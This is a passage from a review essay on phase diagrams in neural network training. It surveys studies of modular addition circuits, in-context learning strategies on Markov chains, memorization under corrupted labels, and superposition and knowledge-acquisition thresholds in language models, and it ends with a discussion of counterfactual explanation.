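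*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats both as versions of one algorithm. A neuron that follows a wave with k = 15 on a circle of 59 numbers responds strongly to numbers about 59/15 ≈ 3.9 apart, so if it responds strongly to a, it also responds strongly to a ± 4. Each group of neurons with the same k narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and combining several groups singles out the right one. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after several divisions. Both kinds of network showed this pattern, so a phase diagram drawn at this level of description would have no boundary between them.

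Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute the Clock more directly. They looked at all neurons with the same k together, just after attention and before the ReLU. The Clock predicts that pairs with the same sum map to the same point on a circle, whereas the Pizza predicts a filled disc of midpoints.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues analyzed the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and found the disc in both. Two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation, and the neurons in both networks responded most strongly when a and b were close together. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

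This is strong evidence against the Clock as Zhong and colleagues describe it, because the disc appears at the step where the two algorithms should differ. But the boundary in their map remains. The two networks still have very different gradients and patterns of scores, which a shared disc doesn't by itself explain. The change across the boundary may be in how later steps use the disc, not in how the network adds.

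The two measures couldn't have settled this. Distance irrelevance is calculated only from the output scores, so it describes behaviour in more detail than accuracy does but doesn't measure anything inside the network. Gradient symmetricity relates the outputs to the embeddings but doesn't measure the steps between them.

An order parameter can sort networks by mechanism only if it measures a step at which the candidate mechanisms differ. For example, networks that concatenate the two embeddings instead of adding them had a very high distance irrelevance in Zhong and colleagues' experiments, which would put them near the Clock. But Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that the neurons in these networks form a torus, the surface of a ring, which separates the networks from both the Clock and the Pizza.

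## Can a boundary be traced to the circuits on its two sides?

Accuracy doesn't distinguish a Clock from a Pizza, and Zhong and colleagues' two measures didn't show what changes inside the networks at the boundary. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) studied a boundary more directly in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. They drew a phase diagram from attention patterns, traced the circuit in each region, and then tested whether the boundary moved when they changed how fast individual circuits learn.

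Their networks do in-context learning, which means that they adapt their predictions to the sequence they are reading while their weights stay fixed.

### Four ways to continue a sequence

*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) introduced the task. A Markov chain is a random process whose next state depends only on its current state. A table of 100 transition probabilities fully describes a chain with ten states. The experimenter draws K such tables at random before training and keeps them fixed. Every training sequence comes from one of these K chains, and the network has to predict each next state from the states so far.

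The sequences are new at every step, so the network can't store them, but it can store the K training chains they come from. A network that memorizes in this sense does well on new sequences from those chains and fails only on new chains.

Gibson and colleagues compare the network's predictions with four ideal strategies:

| Strategy | What it counts in the sequence | How it predicts the next state |
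|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | Single states | Uses their frequencies and ignores the current state |
| 2-Gen | Pairs of neighbouring states | Uses the frequencies of states that followed the current one |
| 1-Mem | Single states | Works out which training chain is likely and uses its stored table |
| 2-Mem | Pairs of neighbouring states | Does the same, with better evidence about the chain |

Suppose the current state is 3, and the sequence so far contains 25 transitions from state 3, five of them to state 7. The 2-Gen strategy gives state 7 a probability of (5 + 1)/(25 + 10) ≈ 0.17. The added 1 and 10 keep the estimate reasonable when counts are low. The 2-Mem strategy instead averages the K stored tables, weighting each by how probable it makes the sequence so far.

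2-Mem has the lowest loss of the four strategies on the training chains, because recognizing one of K chains takes less evidence than estimating 100 probabilities. With 128 chains, 2-Mem gets close to its best loss after about 100 states, while 2-Gen needs about 10,000 to do nearly as well. 2-Mem keeps this advantage over a broad range of K, so networks would memorize throughout that range if they learned whichever strategy had the lowest training loss.

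The phase diagram has K on one axis and training time on the other, so it also shows what a shorter training run would have produced. Nearly all networks start with 1-Gen. When K is below about 94, they change to 1-Mem and then gradually to 2-Mem. Above that value, they change abruptly from 1-Gen to 2-Gen. Many of these networks later gradually change to 2-Mem and lose their ability to predict new chains. Gibson and colleagues estimate that above a second boundary, near K = 7,000, networks would keep 2-Gen however long they trained.

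### The map redrawn from attention

Gibson and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 64 hidden dimensions on sequences of up to 256 states. Each layer has one attention head followed by a feedforward block, a small network that processes every position separately. They first coloured the map by how closely the predictions matched each strategy, then drew it again using order parameters computed from attention:

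- the share of attention that the first layer gives to the previous state
- the share that the second layer gives to states that came right after earlier occurrences of the current state
- the effective number of positions that each layer attends to, which is 256 if attention spreads evenly over 256 positions and 1 if it goes to a single one.

In the 2-Gen and 2-Mem phases, the first layer attends to the previous state. The second layer attends to particular positions in the 2-Gen phase but spreads its attention widely in the 2-Mem phase. These changes occur where the predictions change. But attention doesn't separate 1-Gen from 1-Mem, because the first layer spreads its attention widely in both. That boundary is visible only in the predictions and the circuits.

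Most maps of in-context learning classify networks by their behaviour alone. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained 480 transformers on linear regression, varying the number of tasks and how similar they were. They found three regions, defined by whether the loss on two kinds of new task was above or below 0.01. The map shows where networks generalize, but not whether all the networks in a region use the same circuit.

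### The circuits in the four regions

The blocks of a transformer add their outputs together, so Gibson and colleagues could treat the network as a graph with 23 connections. They removed one connection at a time by replacing the signal it carried with its average over many sequences, and measured how much the predictions changed. The connections that mattered most formed a first version of the circuit. They then removed all the other connections at once to check whether the circuit worked by itself, and adjusted a few connections.

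In the 1-Gen circuit, which is the simplest, the first attention layer averages all the states, and the first feedforward block turns the average into a prediction. The 1-Mem circuit starts with the same average, but both feedforward blocks help combine it with the current state to retrieve a stored table.

The 2-Gen circuit is an induction head that finds every earlier occurrence of the current state and averages the states that followed.

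Like an induction head, the 2-Mem circuit starts by copying the previous state into each position. The first feedforward block then turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector, and the second attention layer averages these vectors over the sequence. Gibson and colleagues call this average a task vector because it identifies the chain. The second feedforward block combines the task vector with the current state to make the prediction.

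The first feedforward block is essential because averaging can destroy the information about pairs. The repeating sequences ABAB… and AABB… contain A and B equally often but have different pairs. If the vector for a pair were the sum of one vector for each state, both sequences would have the same average. The block can make the averages differ by computing a nonlinear function of each pair.

To test this account of the 2-Mem circuit, Gibson and colleagues ran the network on a sequence from one chain, saved the task vector, and inserted it while the network was reading a sequence from another chain. The network then predicted the next state as if the second sequence came from the first chain. This is strong evidence that the task vector carries the network's information about which chain it is reading. The 2-Gen and 2-Mem circuits each need two attention layers, which also explains why both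 phases were missing when the network had only one layer.

The circuits are least clear near the boundary they are supposed to explain. Gibson and colleagues traced the memorizing circuits in networks with K = 32 and the generalizing ones at K = 1,024, both far from the boundary at K = 94. At K = 64 and 128, the 2-Mem circuit didn't reproduce the network's predictions well by itself, and restoring them took many more connections. Swapping task vectors still worked at both values, so the general description probably holds there.

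In another experiment, Gibson and colleagues forced the second attention layer to average evenly over all positions, which makes an induction head impossible. All four phases still appeared once the network had about 100 hidden dimensions, enough for the task vector to hold all 100 transition frequencies. A map based on predictions would show the same four regions for both kinds of network, so tracing the circuits was necessary to find that they generalize by different circuits.

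### The first boundary as a race

Gibson and colleagues explain the boundary near K = 94 by how quickly two circuits form. The 2-Gen circuit takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, while memorizing takes longer with more chains. Above the boundary, 2-Gen forms first. Below it, 1-Mem forms first and reduces the error that would otherwise drive the 2-Gen circuit to develop.

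They illustrate this with a network that mixes the predictions of two circuits, a and b:

prediction = θ·(prediction of a) + (1 − θ)·(prediction of b).

Training raises θ when circuit a gives the correct state a higher probability than circuit b does. It also changes each circuit in proportion to its share, so once θ reaches 0.9, the gradient for circuit b is multiplied by only 0.1. If θ adjusts faster than the circuits themselves, a small early lead can decide the outcome, even if the other circuit would eventually have been better. This sketch doesn't predict a boundary at 94.

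An earlier study derived the race in a simpler setting. In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024), a transformer has to label an item after reading a sequence of labelled items that includes it. It can memorize the labels of K items or copy the right one from the sequence. Early in training, the two quantities that control copying change at rates proportional to

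c/N,

where N is the number of labelled items in the sequence and c is the average probability that the memorizing part gives to the wrong label. Without any memorization, c is 1/2. When c has fallen to 0.01, copying develops 50 times more slowly, and if memorization becomes perfect first, copying never develops. If the network doesn't have enough capacity to memorize perfectly, c stays above zero and copying always develops eventually. The same equations therefore allow for a boundary set by speed or by capacity, and Nguyen and Reddy conclude that speed determined it in their network.

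For the Markov chains, Gibson and colleagues also calculated how long the 2-Gen circuit takes to form when K is very large. They reduced the transformer to a few parameters, two of which matter most. One sets how strongly the first layer attends to the previous state, and the other sets how strongly the second layer matches states. Small statistical regularities in the sequences increase both. For example, a chain is slightly more likely than average to return to the state it has just left. With sequences of fixed length N, the predicted time is proportional to N/H_N, where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. Doubling N from 256 to 512 should therefore make the circuit take about 1.8 times as long to form.

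Plain gradient descent followed this trend. When Gibson and colleagues removed the tendency to return by resampling one state, attention to the previous state grew with the square of time instead of linearly, again as predicted. But they found that more sophisticated optimizers and position encodings, like those in their main experiments, introduce effects that the theory doesn't cover.

### Moving the first boundary

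If the boundary depends on a race between the two circuits, slowing one of them should move it. Gibson and colleagues tested this by cutting the gradient on the first layer's attention to the previous state to a tenth of its size, without changing how the network computes its predictions. The 2-Gen circuit needs this attention, but 1-Mem doesn't. With the smaller gradient, networks needed about twice as many chains to generalize, although they were also trained for ten times as many steps.

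In a second experiment, the network received the identity of the true chain as an extra input to its second feedforward block. This made memorizing faster and raised the boundary about tenfold. Separate runs confirmed that each change mainly affected the intended circuit.

The first experiment is the better test. A boundary near K = 94 could also come from a loss crossing, since the ideal 1-Mem strategy's loss rises with K and eventually exceeds 2-Gen's. Slowing the 2-Gen circuit doesn't change the loss of either strategy, so a loss crossing can't explain why the boundary moved. Telling the network which chain it is reading lowers the loss 1-Mem can achieve, because that loss rises with K only when the chain is hard to identify. The tenfold shift may therefore combine faster learning with this lower loss.

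Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks from different random starts on the same 94 chains. Some developed an induction head early, and the others hadn't developed one after 50,000 steps. Nguyen and Reddy found the same split near the boundary in their task. The split is further evidence for a race between circuits, because small differences at the start can determine which circuit gets ahead.

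Starting weights can also serve as the axes of a map. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026), a three-layer transformer with one attention head per layer can form an induction head from any two of its layers. The map shows which of the three possible circuits develops for each combination of two starting values. The boundary is sharp between some pairs of circuits but not between two that share a component. The paper's explanation is that these two circuits help each other develop. If so, a boundary's sharpness depends partly on how much the circuits on its two sides have in common.

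### The second boundary as a limit on storage

Between the two boundaries, networks learn 2-Gen first and memorize later. Gibson and colleagues measured the delay from the appearance of 2-Gen until the training loss fell below that of the ideal 2-Gen strategy, which is possible only with some memorization. They fitted the delay with a term proportional to

1/(K₂ − K)²,

which becomes infinite at K₂ ≈ 7,000. They also estimated what fraction of the chains each network would eventually memorize. Above about 256 chains this fraction declined, and a straight line through the results reached zero near K = 5,000.

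Both estimates are extrapolations, because a network that hasn't memorized yet might still do so with more training. Compared with its value at very small K, the fitted term is only four times as large at K = 3,500 but 100 times as large at K = 6,300. Most of the evidence for a divergence would therefore have to come from the networks that take longest to train. The same fit also gives both the exponent and the position of the boundary.

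To find what limits memorization, Gibson and colleagues built a reduced network that keeps only the steps of the 2-Mem circuit. The number of chains at which it stopped outperforming 2-Gen grew roughly exponentially with the size of the task vector, for sizes below 100. Removing a hidden layer from the part that decodes the task vector reduced this number about tenfold, while adding one to the part that encodes pairs had almost no effect. They conclude that retrieving the right table is the main difficulty and recognizing the chain is comparatively easy.

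This makes a storage limit plausible but doesn't explain the value of 7,000. The standard version of the reduced network has a decoder with two hidden layers, while the full transformer's decoder has only one. With one hidden layer, the reduced network's limit was around 100 chains. These limits also came from runs of 400,000 steps, so they could rise with longer training.

A simple storage limit also wouldn't make memorization disappear. If a network could hold 1,000 chains, it could still memorize a tenth of the chains when K = 10,000. The fraction can reach zero only if adding chains makes each one harder to store, perhaps because their task vectors become difficult to tell apart. The evidence for the first boundary is stronger, because Gibson and colleagues moved it in the full transformer by changing one circuit.

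### A trade-off between loss and complexity

Park and colleagues had already described the four phases as a competition between algorithms. A weighted average of the four strategies fitted each network's predictions almost perfectly. Weights fitted on the training chains also predicted how well the network would do on new chains, including when it would lose the ability to generalize. The weights show which strategy dominates at each point but don't explain why its weight grows.

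Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, propose an explanation that doesn't involve circuits. They treat training as a rational choice between a memorizing and a generalizing predictor. The memorizing predictor has a lower training loss, but it is more complex because it has to contain all K tasks. After t training steps, the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorizing is

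γ·t^(1 − α)·ΔL − ΔC.

Here ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is, and ΔC is the penalty for its extra complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. They then fit three numbers to the trained networks. Two of these, α and γ, set how fast evidence accumulates, and the third sets how strongly complexity counts.

The complexity penalty dominates early in training, so networks generalize first. The loss term grows with t and eventually favours memorizing. The two are equal at

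t* = (ΔC/(γΔL))^(1/(1 − α)).

For example, if α is 1/2 and ΔC is proportional to K while ΔL stays the same, doubling the number of tasks makes generalization last four times as long.

The formula predicts the behavior of trained networks very well. Wurgaft and colleagues tested it on drawing balls from urns, linear regression and classification. The predicted odds correlated with the networks' measured position between the two predictors at 0.99 for urns and 0.98 for classification. The formula also reproduced the boundaries in 72 maps with different widths, sequence lengths and task sizes. However, each task has only two main strategies, and they leave the four strategies for Markov chains to future work.

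The two accounts make different predictions about the first boundary. Slowing the 2-Gen circuit doesn't change the loss or complexity of any strategy, so Wurgaft and colleagues' formula predicts no shift if its parameters stay fixed. Refitting the parameters doesn't obviously help, because slower learning would most naturally mean a smaller γ. A smaller γ favours the simpler, generalizing predictor, but Gibson and colleagues' networks memorized more.

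They also differ on individual runs. The formula gives a single mixture for each combination of K and t, so a network on the boundary should give both predictors equal weight. Gibson and colleagues instead found that some networks had developed an induction head and others had not. The average over many such networks could still look like the predicted mixture, so the formula may describe average behaviour well without describing how any one network arrives at it.

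At the second boundary, the predictions differ only for very long training. In the formula, t* is finite as long as memorizing gives even slightly lower loss, so a network trained on more than 7,000 chains should eventually memorize them, but if storage is the limit, it never will. Wurgaft and colleagues found that their networks drifted towards memorizing even with many tasks, but that memorization came later than predicted at the two longest times measured. They attribute the delay to the learning-rate schedule, although a storage limit could have a similar effect.

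Making the network larger doesn't distinguish the accounts. When Park and colleagues made their transformer four times wider, it needed 16 times as many chains before 2-Gen appeared. They infer that the wider network memorizes faster, which fits the race account. Wurgaft and colleagues found a similar shift with wider feedforward blocks and describe it as a smaller penalty on complexity. A larger network also has more room for storage, which could also explain the shift.

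### Networks trained on wrong answers

Experiments on modular addition can also connect a boundary to its mechanisms, by measuring memorization and generalization separately. *To Grok or Not to Grok* (Doshi, Das and colleagues, 2023) replaces some of the training answers with random ones, which a network can get right only by memorizing them. The held-out answers are all correct, so accuracy on them tests whether the network has learned the rule.

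Doshi and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 500 neurons on addition modulo 97. Their phase diagrams have the data fraction on one axis and the share of corrupted answers on the other, with a separate map for each strength of weight decay. The following runs used half the table and corrupted 35% of the training answers:

| Weight decay λ | Region | Corrupted answers | Held-out answers |
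|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Coexistence | Memorized | Correct |
| 5 | Partial inversion | Partly memorized | Correct |
| 15 | Full inversion | Ignored | Correct |
| 20 | Forgetting | Ignored, then all accuracy lost | Correct at first, then lost |

"Inversion" means test accuracy is higher than training accuracy. In the full inversion run, the network gives the true answers even to the corrupted examples, so training accuracy levels off at about 65%. With little data or many corrupted answers, networks memorize the whole training set and get almost no held-out answers right.

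As in maps of grokking, some of the boundaries depend on thresholds. Coexistence requires at least 90% accuracy on both sets. If only 5% of the training answers are corrupted, a network that ignores the corrupted answers still reaches 95% training accuracy, so it counts as coexistence even though it has memorized none of those answers.

Stronger weight decay also let networks generalize from less data. But Doshi and colleagues stopped these runs after 2,000 steps, so, as in Kataria's sweep, the networks with weaker decay may simply have needed more time.

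### Removing the memorizing neurons

To look inside the networks, Doshi and colleagues used the fact that generalizing neurons have periodic weights. They split each neuron's weights into waves of different frequencies, with sizes a₁, a₂ and so on, and calculated

Σaₖ⁴ / (Σaₖ²)².

The inverse participation ratio is 1 if only one component is nonzero and 1/P if all P components are equally large. In the coexistence region, neurons formed two groups, one with high ratios and one with low ratios.

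They then removed neurons one at a time from a trained network. Removing the least periodic neurons first reduced accuracy on the corrupted answers and left test accuracy high. Removing the most periodic ones first reduced test accuracy, while the network still reproduced the corrupted answers. This is good evidence that the two groups have different functions. In the full inversion region produced by weight decay, the less periodic, memorizing group had almost disappeared, so this boundary corresponds to a change in the network's parts.

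Networks can also fall in the same region for a different reason. Batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's output during training, also produced full inversion, but the memorizing neurons were still there, and the learned scaling factors weakened their outputs. A map coloured by accuracy therefore can't show whether networks lack memorizing neurons or suppress them.

The neurons also don't always separate so neatly. Doshi and colleagues' main networks square each neuron's input, whereas Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained ReLU networks on addition modulo 113 and found that individual neurons contributed to both memorization and generalization. Dividing the neurons into two groups improved test accuracy only to a limited extent. Keeping every neuron but reducing its weights to their strongest frequency worked much better. With 80% of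 the training answers corrupted, this filtered network was almost perfect on the held-out answers, while the discarded part of the weights still reproduced many of the corrupted answers.

The unfiltered networks had therefore learned the rule, but memorization hid it in their outputs. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports an even larger difference, between 0.40% accuracy for networks trained on corrupted answers and 95.8% for idealized networks built from the timing of the waves in their weights. The experimenters supplied the idealized networks' regular form, so the result shows that the trained weights contain information about the rule, but not that the trained networks could use it. Liu and Lu's filter adds less from outside because it only removes parts of the existing weights. Both results suggest that the boundary of the memorization region can mark where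 a rule starts to determine the outputs, which may be well after the network has begun to learn it.

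## Do the boundaries carry over to language models?

A boundary from toy networks could carry over to language models in three ways. The same regions could appear, such as memorization on small training sets and generalization on large ones. The boundary between them could follow the same formula. Or the same mechanism could produce the boundary. A matching formula isn't enough to show that the mechanism is the same, because linear models reproduce the 1/λ boundary of grokking without learning any features.

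### Width, when nobody knows the features

Nobody knows how many features a language model has or how often each is active, so placing one on the toy model's phase diagram requires estimating both.

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore take the features to be tokens, the words and word pieces that a language model reads and writes. The number of features n is then the size of the vocabulary. The feature directions are the rows of the language-model head, the final matrix that turns the hidden numbers into a score for each token.

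Their toy model predicts how the loss depends on the width m. Suppose the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^b. With weak superposition, the network does not represent rare features, and in the ideal case the loss falls as 1/m^(b − 1) for b above 1. With strong superposition, it represents all features, and the loss follows their average squared overlap, which falls as 1/m, as long as b is below about 1.5.

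Liu, Liu and Gore then examined four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The squared overlaps in the heads roughly followed 1/m. They fitted the loss with

L = C/m^a + L₀,

where L₀ is the part that doesn't depend on model size, such as the unpredictability of text. The fit gave a = 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for another family, Chinchilla, imply 0.88 ± 0.06. Token frequencies have a b close to 1, for which weak superposition predicts a much slower decline, so the fit favours strong superposition.

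But wider models in these families are also deeper, and the other layers contribute to the loss too. Liu, Liu and Gore argue that this contribution should shrink at a similar rate, because a well-proportioned model balances the two. If so, the exponent can't show how much of the improvement comes from reduced overlap. Shi and colleagues conclude that the measurements support an interpretation of the head but don't identify the mechanism of loss scaling in the whole network. They suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when width or feature statistics change.

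The study therefore shows that a formula from one region of the toy model's phase diagram also describes language models. It doesn't locate a boundary, because all the language models seem to be in the same region. Why they are there is also unclear, since the toy model needed negative weight decay for strong superposition and language models don't.

Sarkar and Deka came closer to placing a language model on the phase diagram. They estimated the features of Pythia-410M with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few directions from a large set. In layer 12, they counted 28,665 directions in use, of which about 218 were active at a time. With these counts as n and Ē, the expression Ē ln(n/Ē), which Guo and colleagues also derived, gives a critical width of 1,065. The model's width is 1,024, which would put it just below the boundary of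 full representation.

The result depends heavily on what counts as a feature. If the features are Pythia's 50,304 tokens and one is active at a time, the same formula gives a critical width of about 11, which would put the model far above the boundary. However, the formula isn't meant for so few active features.

Even with sparse autoencoders, the estimate of the critical width is sensitive to the number of active directions. Doubling the total number of directions would raise the critical width only to about 1,220, but doubling the number of active ones would raise it to about 1,830. The number of active directions depends on a sparsity penalty the experimenter chooses. For layer 8, Sarkar and Deka give the number of active directions as 235 in one place and about 7,400 in another. The larger figure would raise the critical width from about 1,150 to more than 10,000.

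To test the prediction, they trained five students of different widths to reproduce the model's outputs. The table gives the predicted and measured losses, which are in different units.

| Student width | Features lost (predicted) | Loss from lost features (predicted) | Loss per token (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 25,219 | 0.0795 | 1.320 |
| 256 | 21,773 | 0.0400 | 1.008 |
| 512 | 14,881 | 0.0111 | 0.733 |
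| 768 | 7,989 | 0.0016 | 0.652 |
| 1,024 | 1,097 | 0.0001 | 0.586 |

The measured losses have the predicted order and are nearly a linear function of the predicted losses (R² = 0.993), with an intercept of about 0.6. However, a power law with no critical width fits slightly better (R² = 0.998), though it has one more adjustable constant. All five widths are below 1,065, so the experiment can't show a change at the boundary.

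The intercept is a problem too. Sarkar and Deka attribute it to the architecture, but the widest student has the same width and depth as its teacher and could in principle copy it exactly. Its remaining loss more likely comes from the training, which covered only about 490 million tokens.

Sarkar and Deka also tested whether six broad properties, such as being in French or containing code, could still be read from the hidden layers. All six could, even in the narrowest student, which should have lost 88% of its features. They suggest that it lost thousands of finer features instead, but leave testing individual features to future work. The experiment is therefore compatible with the toy mechanism but provides little evidence for it.

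### From memorizing text to generalizing

In *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to test whether the boundary for the amount of data carries over to language models. They trained one-layer transformers from scratch to classify IMDB film reviews and Yelp reviews as positive or negative. To produce grokking, they multiplied the usual starting weights by 10 and used a weak weight decay of 0.01. On IMDB, test accuracy stayed near 50%, no better than guessing, until about step 350,000 and then rose to about 87%.

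Much of this delay probably comes from the enlarged weights. With a learning rate of 0.001, weight decay shrinks the weights by a fraction of 0.00001 per step. Undoing a tenfold enlargement therefore takes

ln(10)/0.00001 ≈ 230,000 steps.

When Zhu and colleagues varied the amount of data, they found the familiar order of memorization, delayed generalization and fast generalization, but the change was more gradual than in modular addition. On IMDB, accuracy rose from about 67% to 80%. On Yelp, training on a tenth of the data lowered accuracy by only about five percentage points.

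They define the critical data size as the smallest training set that reaches a chosen accuracy. Any rising accuracy curve has such a point, so its existence is weak evidence for a boundary. The peak in the number of steps to generalization near that size is stronger evidence. As they point out, their definition differs from Varma and colleagues' critical dataset size, which is defined by the relative efficiency of two circuits. They show that the same regions can appear in a language task under settings chosen to produce them, but they don't test Varma and colleagues' mechanism.

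In these experiments, which covered widths from 16 to 256 and two to six layers, larger models needed more data to generalize. *Language Diffusion Models are Associative Memories Capable of Retrieving Unseen Data* (2026) reports the same trend in models that generate text by repairing corrupted tokens. When trained on little data, these models restored training text perfectly but failed on new text. With more data, the two recovery rates converged, but the larger model needed a much larger share of the data before this happened.

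A limit on storage would explain why larger models memorize for longer. Morris and colleagues report results on double descent that fit this, but they measured capacity only in transformers with 100,000 to 20 million parameters and offer their explanation only as "one theory".

They also used the ratio of capacity to dataset size to predict how well one can tell from a model's loss whether it was trained on a given text, where random guessing scores 0.5. They fitted a formula to smaller models and used it to choose three dataset sizes that should give scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The measured scores were 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96, so the formula still works at this size. But because the formula describes a smooth curve, its success here doesn't show that the boundary of generalization follows it too.

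Song and Ye's results suggest that capacity isn't the whole mechanism, since many of their transformers had room to memorize the training set but generalized immediately. The time to memorize random labels also grew exponentially with the share of capacity the labels filled, roughly tripling for each additional 10% of capacity. Capacity can therefore affect the outcome by slowing memorization long before the model is full. The number of bits per parameter doesn't carry over either, since Song and Ye's estimate is less than a quarter of Morris and colleagues'.

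### Thresholds for learning facts

The clearest boundaries in language models concern facts that make up a small part of the training text. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models with the Pythia architecture, ranging from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on a mix of invented biographies and web text. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They counted a fact as memorized if the model correctly completed a sentence about the person.

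One control parameter Gu and colleagues varied was the mixing ratio r, the share of biographies in the training text. With 320,000 biographies, models with 70 million parameters memorized almost nothing up to r = 0.25 and started to improve above 0.3. With 1.28 million biographies, models with 410 million parameters memorized almost nothing up to r = 0.3 but 80% of the facts at r = 0.4. When they fixed r and varied model size instead, accuracy again rose steeply from near zero. The loss on the biographies also changed sharply, so the effect doesn't come only from scoring answers by exact match.

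Too little training doesn't easily explain this boundary. At r = 0.2, Gu and colleagues trained the smaller model 16 times longer, until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times, and accuracy was still near zero. As r fell, the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy grew even faster than an exponential fit predicted.

Their explanation is that a model has a limited capacity of M bits and spends each bit where it lowers the total loss the most. A bit spent on a fact is worth more if the fact appears more often. A bit spent on web text is worth less as the model grows, because the model has already learned the most useful patterns. If the web loss falls as M^(−a), the next bit lowers it by an amount proportional to M^(−a − 1). A fact is worth storing only if its frequency in the training text exceeds

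f* ∝ 1/M^(a + 1).

Under this power law, the best use of capacity changes steeply but continuously, whereas Gu and colleagues say it can change discontinuously. Once a model exceeds the threshold size, it uses all additional capacity for the biographies until it has stored them all. With a = 0.283, Gu and colleagues' estimate for web text, raising r from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers the threshold size by about 29%. A model just below the threshold at r = 0.3 could then use up to about 29% of its capacity for biographies, which may be enough to store most of them.

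To test the formula, they varied how often different biographies appeared and measured the lowest frequency at which models still remembered 80% of the facts. This threshold fell with model size M as M^(−1.152), compared with a predicted M^(−1.283). A model ten times larger could therefore learn facts roughly 14 times rarer, instead of the predicted 19 times. The agreement is reasonable, but the measured exponent is about as close to −1 as to the prediction, and an exponent of −1 would make the threshold inversely proportional to model size.

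Gu and colleagues also tested the explanation by discarding some of the biographies while keeping r the same, so that each remaining one appeared more often. A model with 410 million parameters remembered almost none of the 1.28 million biographies when trained on all of them, but reached an accuracy of about 37% when trained on half. With 62.5% of them, accuracy was near zero. The theory predicts this surprising gain from less data, but more frequent facts are also easier to learn, so the result doesn't rule out a limit on learning speed.

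The evidence for real facts is less direct because Gu and colleagues used Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for how often a fact appears in training data. In the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, larger models could answer questions about less popular topics. The minimum popularity a topic needed roughly followed a power law in model size, with an exponent that differed between families.

*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly compares recall of bibliographic records with citation counts. The output began to shift from invented to memorized records at around 90 citations and was almost word for word above 1,248. Neither comparison varied a training condition, so the thresholds could also reflect other differences between well-known and obscure items.

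### Looking for the mechanism

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) derived a similar boundary in a toy model and then looked for its cause inside language models. The toy network learns 32 linear regression tasks that appear at different frequencies. Each task depends on several features, and a feature's utility is the task's frequency multiplied by the feature's share of the task's variance. A network of width m has the lowest loss if it keeps the m features with the highest utility.

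Suppose there are 32 tasks, where task k has a frequency proportional to 1/k and its j-th feature contributes in proportion to 1/j². The utility of that feature is then proportional to 1/(kj²). The best feature of the rarest task has 1/32 of the utility of the best feature overall, and 43 features of more common tasks have a higher utility, since kj² is below 32 for 43 combinations of k and j. A network of width 32 could store one feature of every task, but it gets a lower loss by ignoring the rarest task and learning more about the common ones.

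This toy model has no superposition because its feature directions are perpendicular. But it allocates limited room according to marginal benefit, as in Gu and colleagues' theory and Scherlis and colleagues' account of capacity.

Huang and colleagues also studied how training produces this ranking. They withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then presented it in a single batch, keeping its average frequency the same. Narrow networks learned a little from each such batch but lost it before the next, while wide networks kept what they had learned and built on it. This is because a wide network can learn the common tasks almost completely, after which their gradients become small and no longer overwrite the features of the rare task.

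They then trained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with invented tasks of controlled frequency and complexity. Only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks, so the same regions appeared as in the toy model. The larger models also represented more of the tasks' features, and their gradients for different tasks interfered less with each other. The toy model's formula for the critical width is harder to apply to language models, because it requires knowing the utility of every competing feature in the training text.

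Of these studies, this one gives the most direct evidence that a mechanism carries over, because it measured the proposed cause inside the language models. But larger models differ from smaller ones in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show that reduced interference lets them learn rare tasks. A stronger test would change the interference in a model of fixed size, much as Gibson and colleagues slowed a single circuit to see whether the boundary moved.

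## Does a phase boundary explain a mechanism or only say when it occurs?

Whether a phase boundary explains why a network has its mechanism depends partly on what we mean by explaining. Some philosophers of science hold that we explain an outcome by showing what it depends on, which a phase diagram seems to do. Others hold that we explain a mechanism by describing its parts and how they work together, and most phase diagrams don't describe any parts.

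### What would have been different

The philosopher James Woodward argues, most fully in *Making Things Happen* (2003), that an explanation has to show how the outcome would have changed if things had been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* illustrates this with a man who takes birth control pills and doesn't get pregnant. The pills don't explain why he didn't get pregnant, because he wouldn't have without them either.

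Applied to phase diagrams, the argument goes:

1. We explain an outcome by showing how it would have differed under other conditions.
2. A phase boundary shows how the outcome of training would have differed under other conditions.
3. So a phase boundary explains the outcome of training.

According to the loss formulas, a network with p = 0.3 that stores two equally important features in superposition would have dropped the second feature if that feature had been a tenth as important. This counterfactual is about the mechanism because the phase diagram's order parameter comes from the weights. If a phase diagram is coloured by accuracy, the same argument shows only that the boundary explains the network's accuracy.

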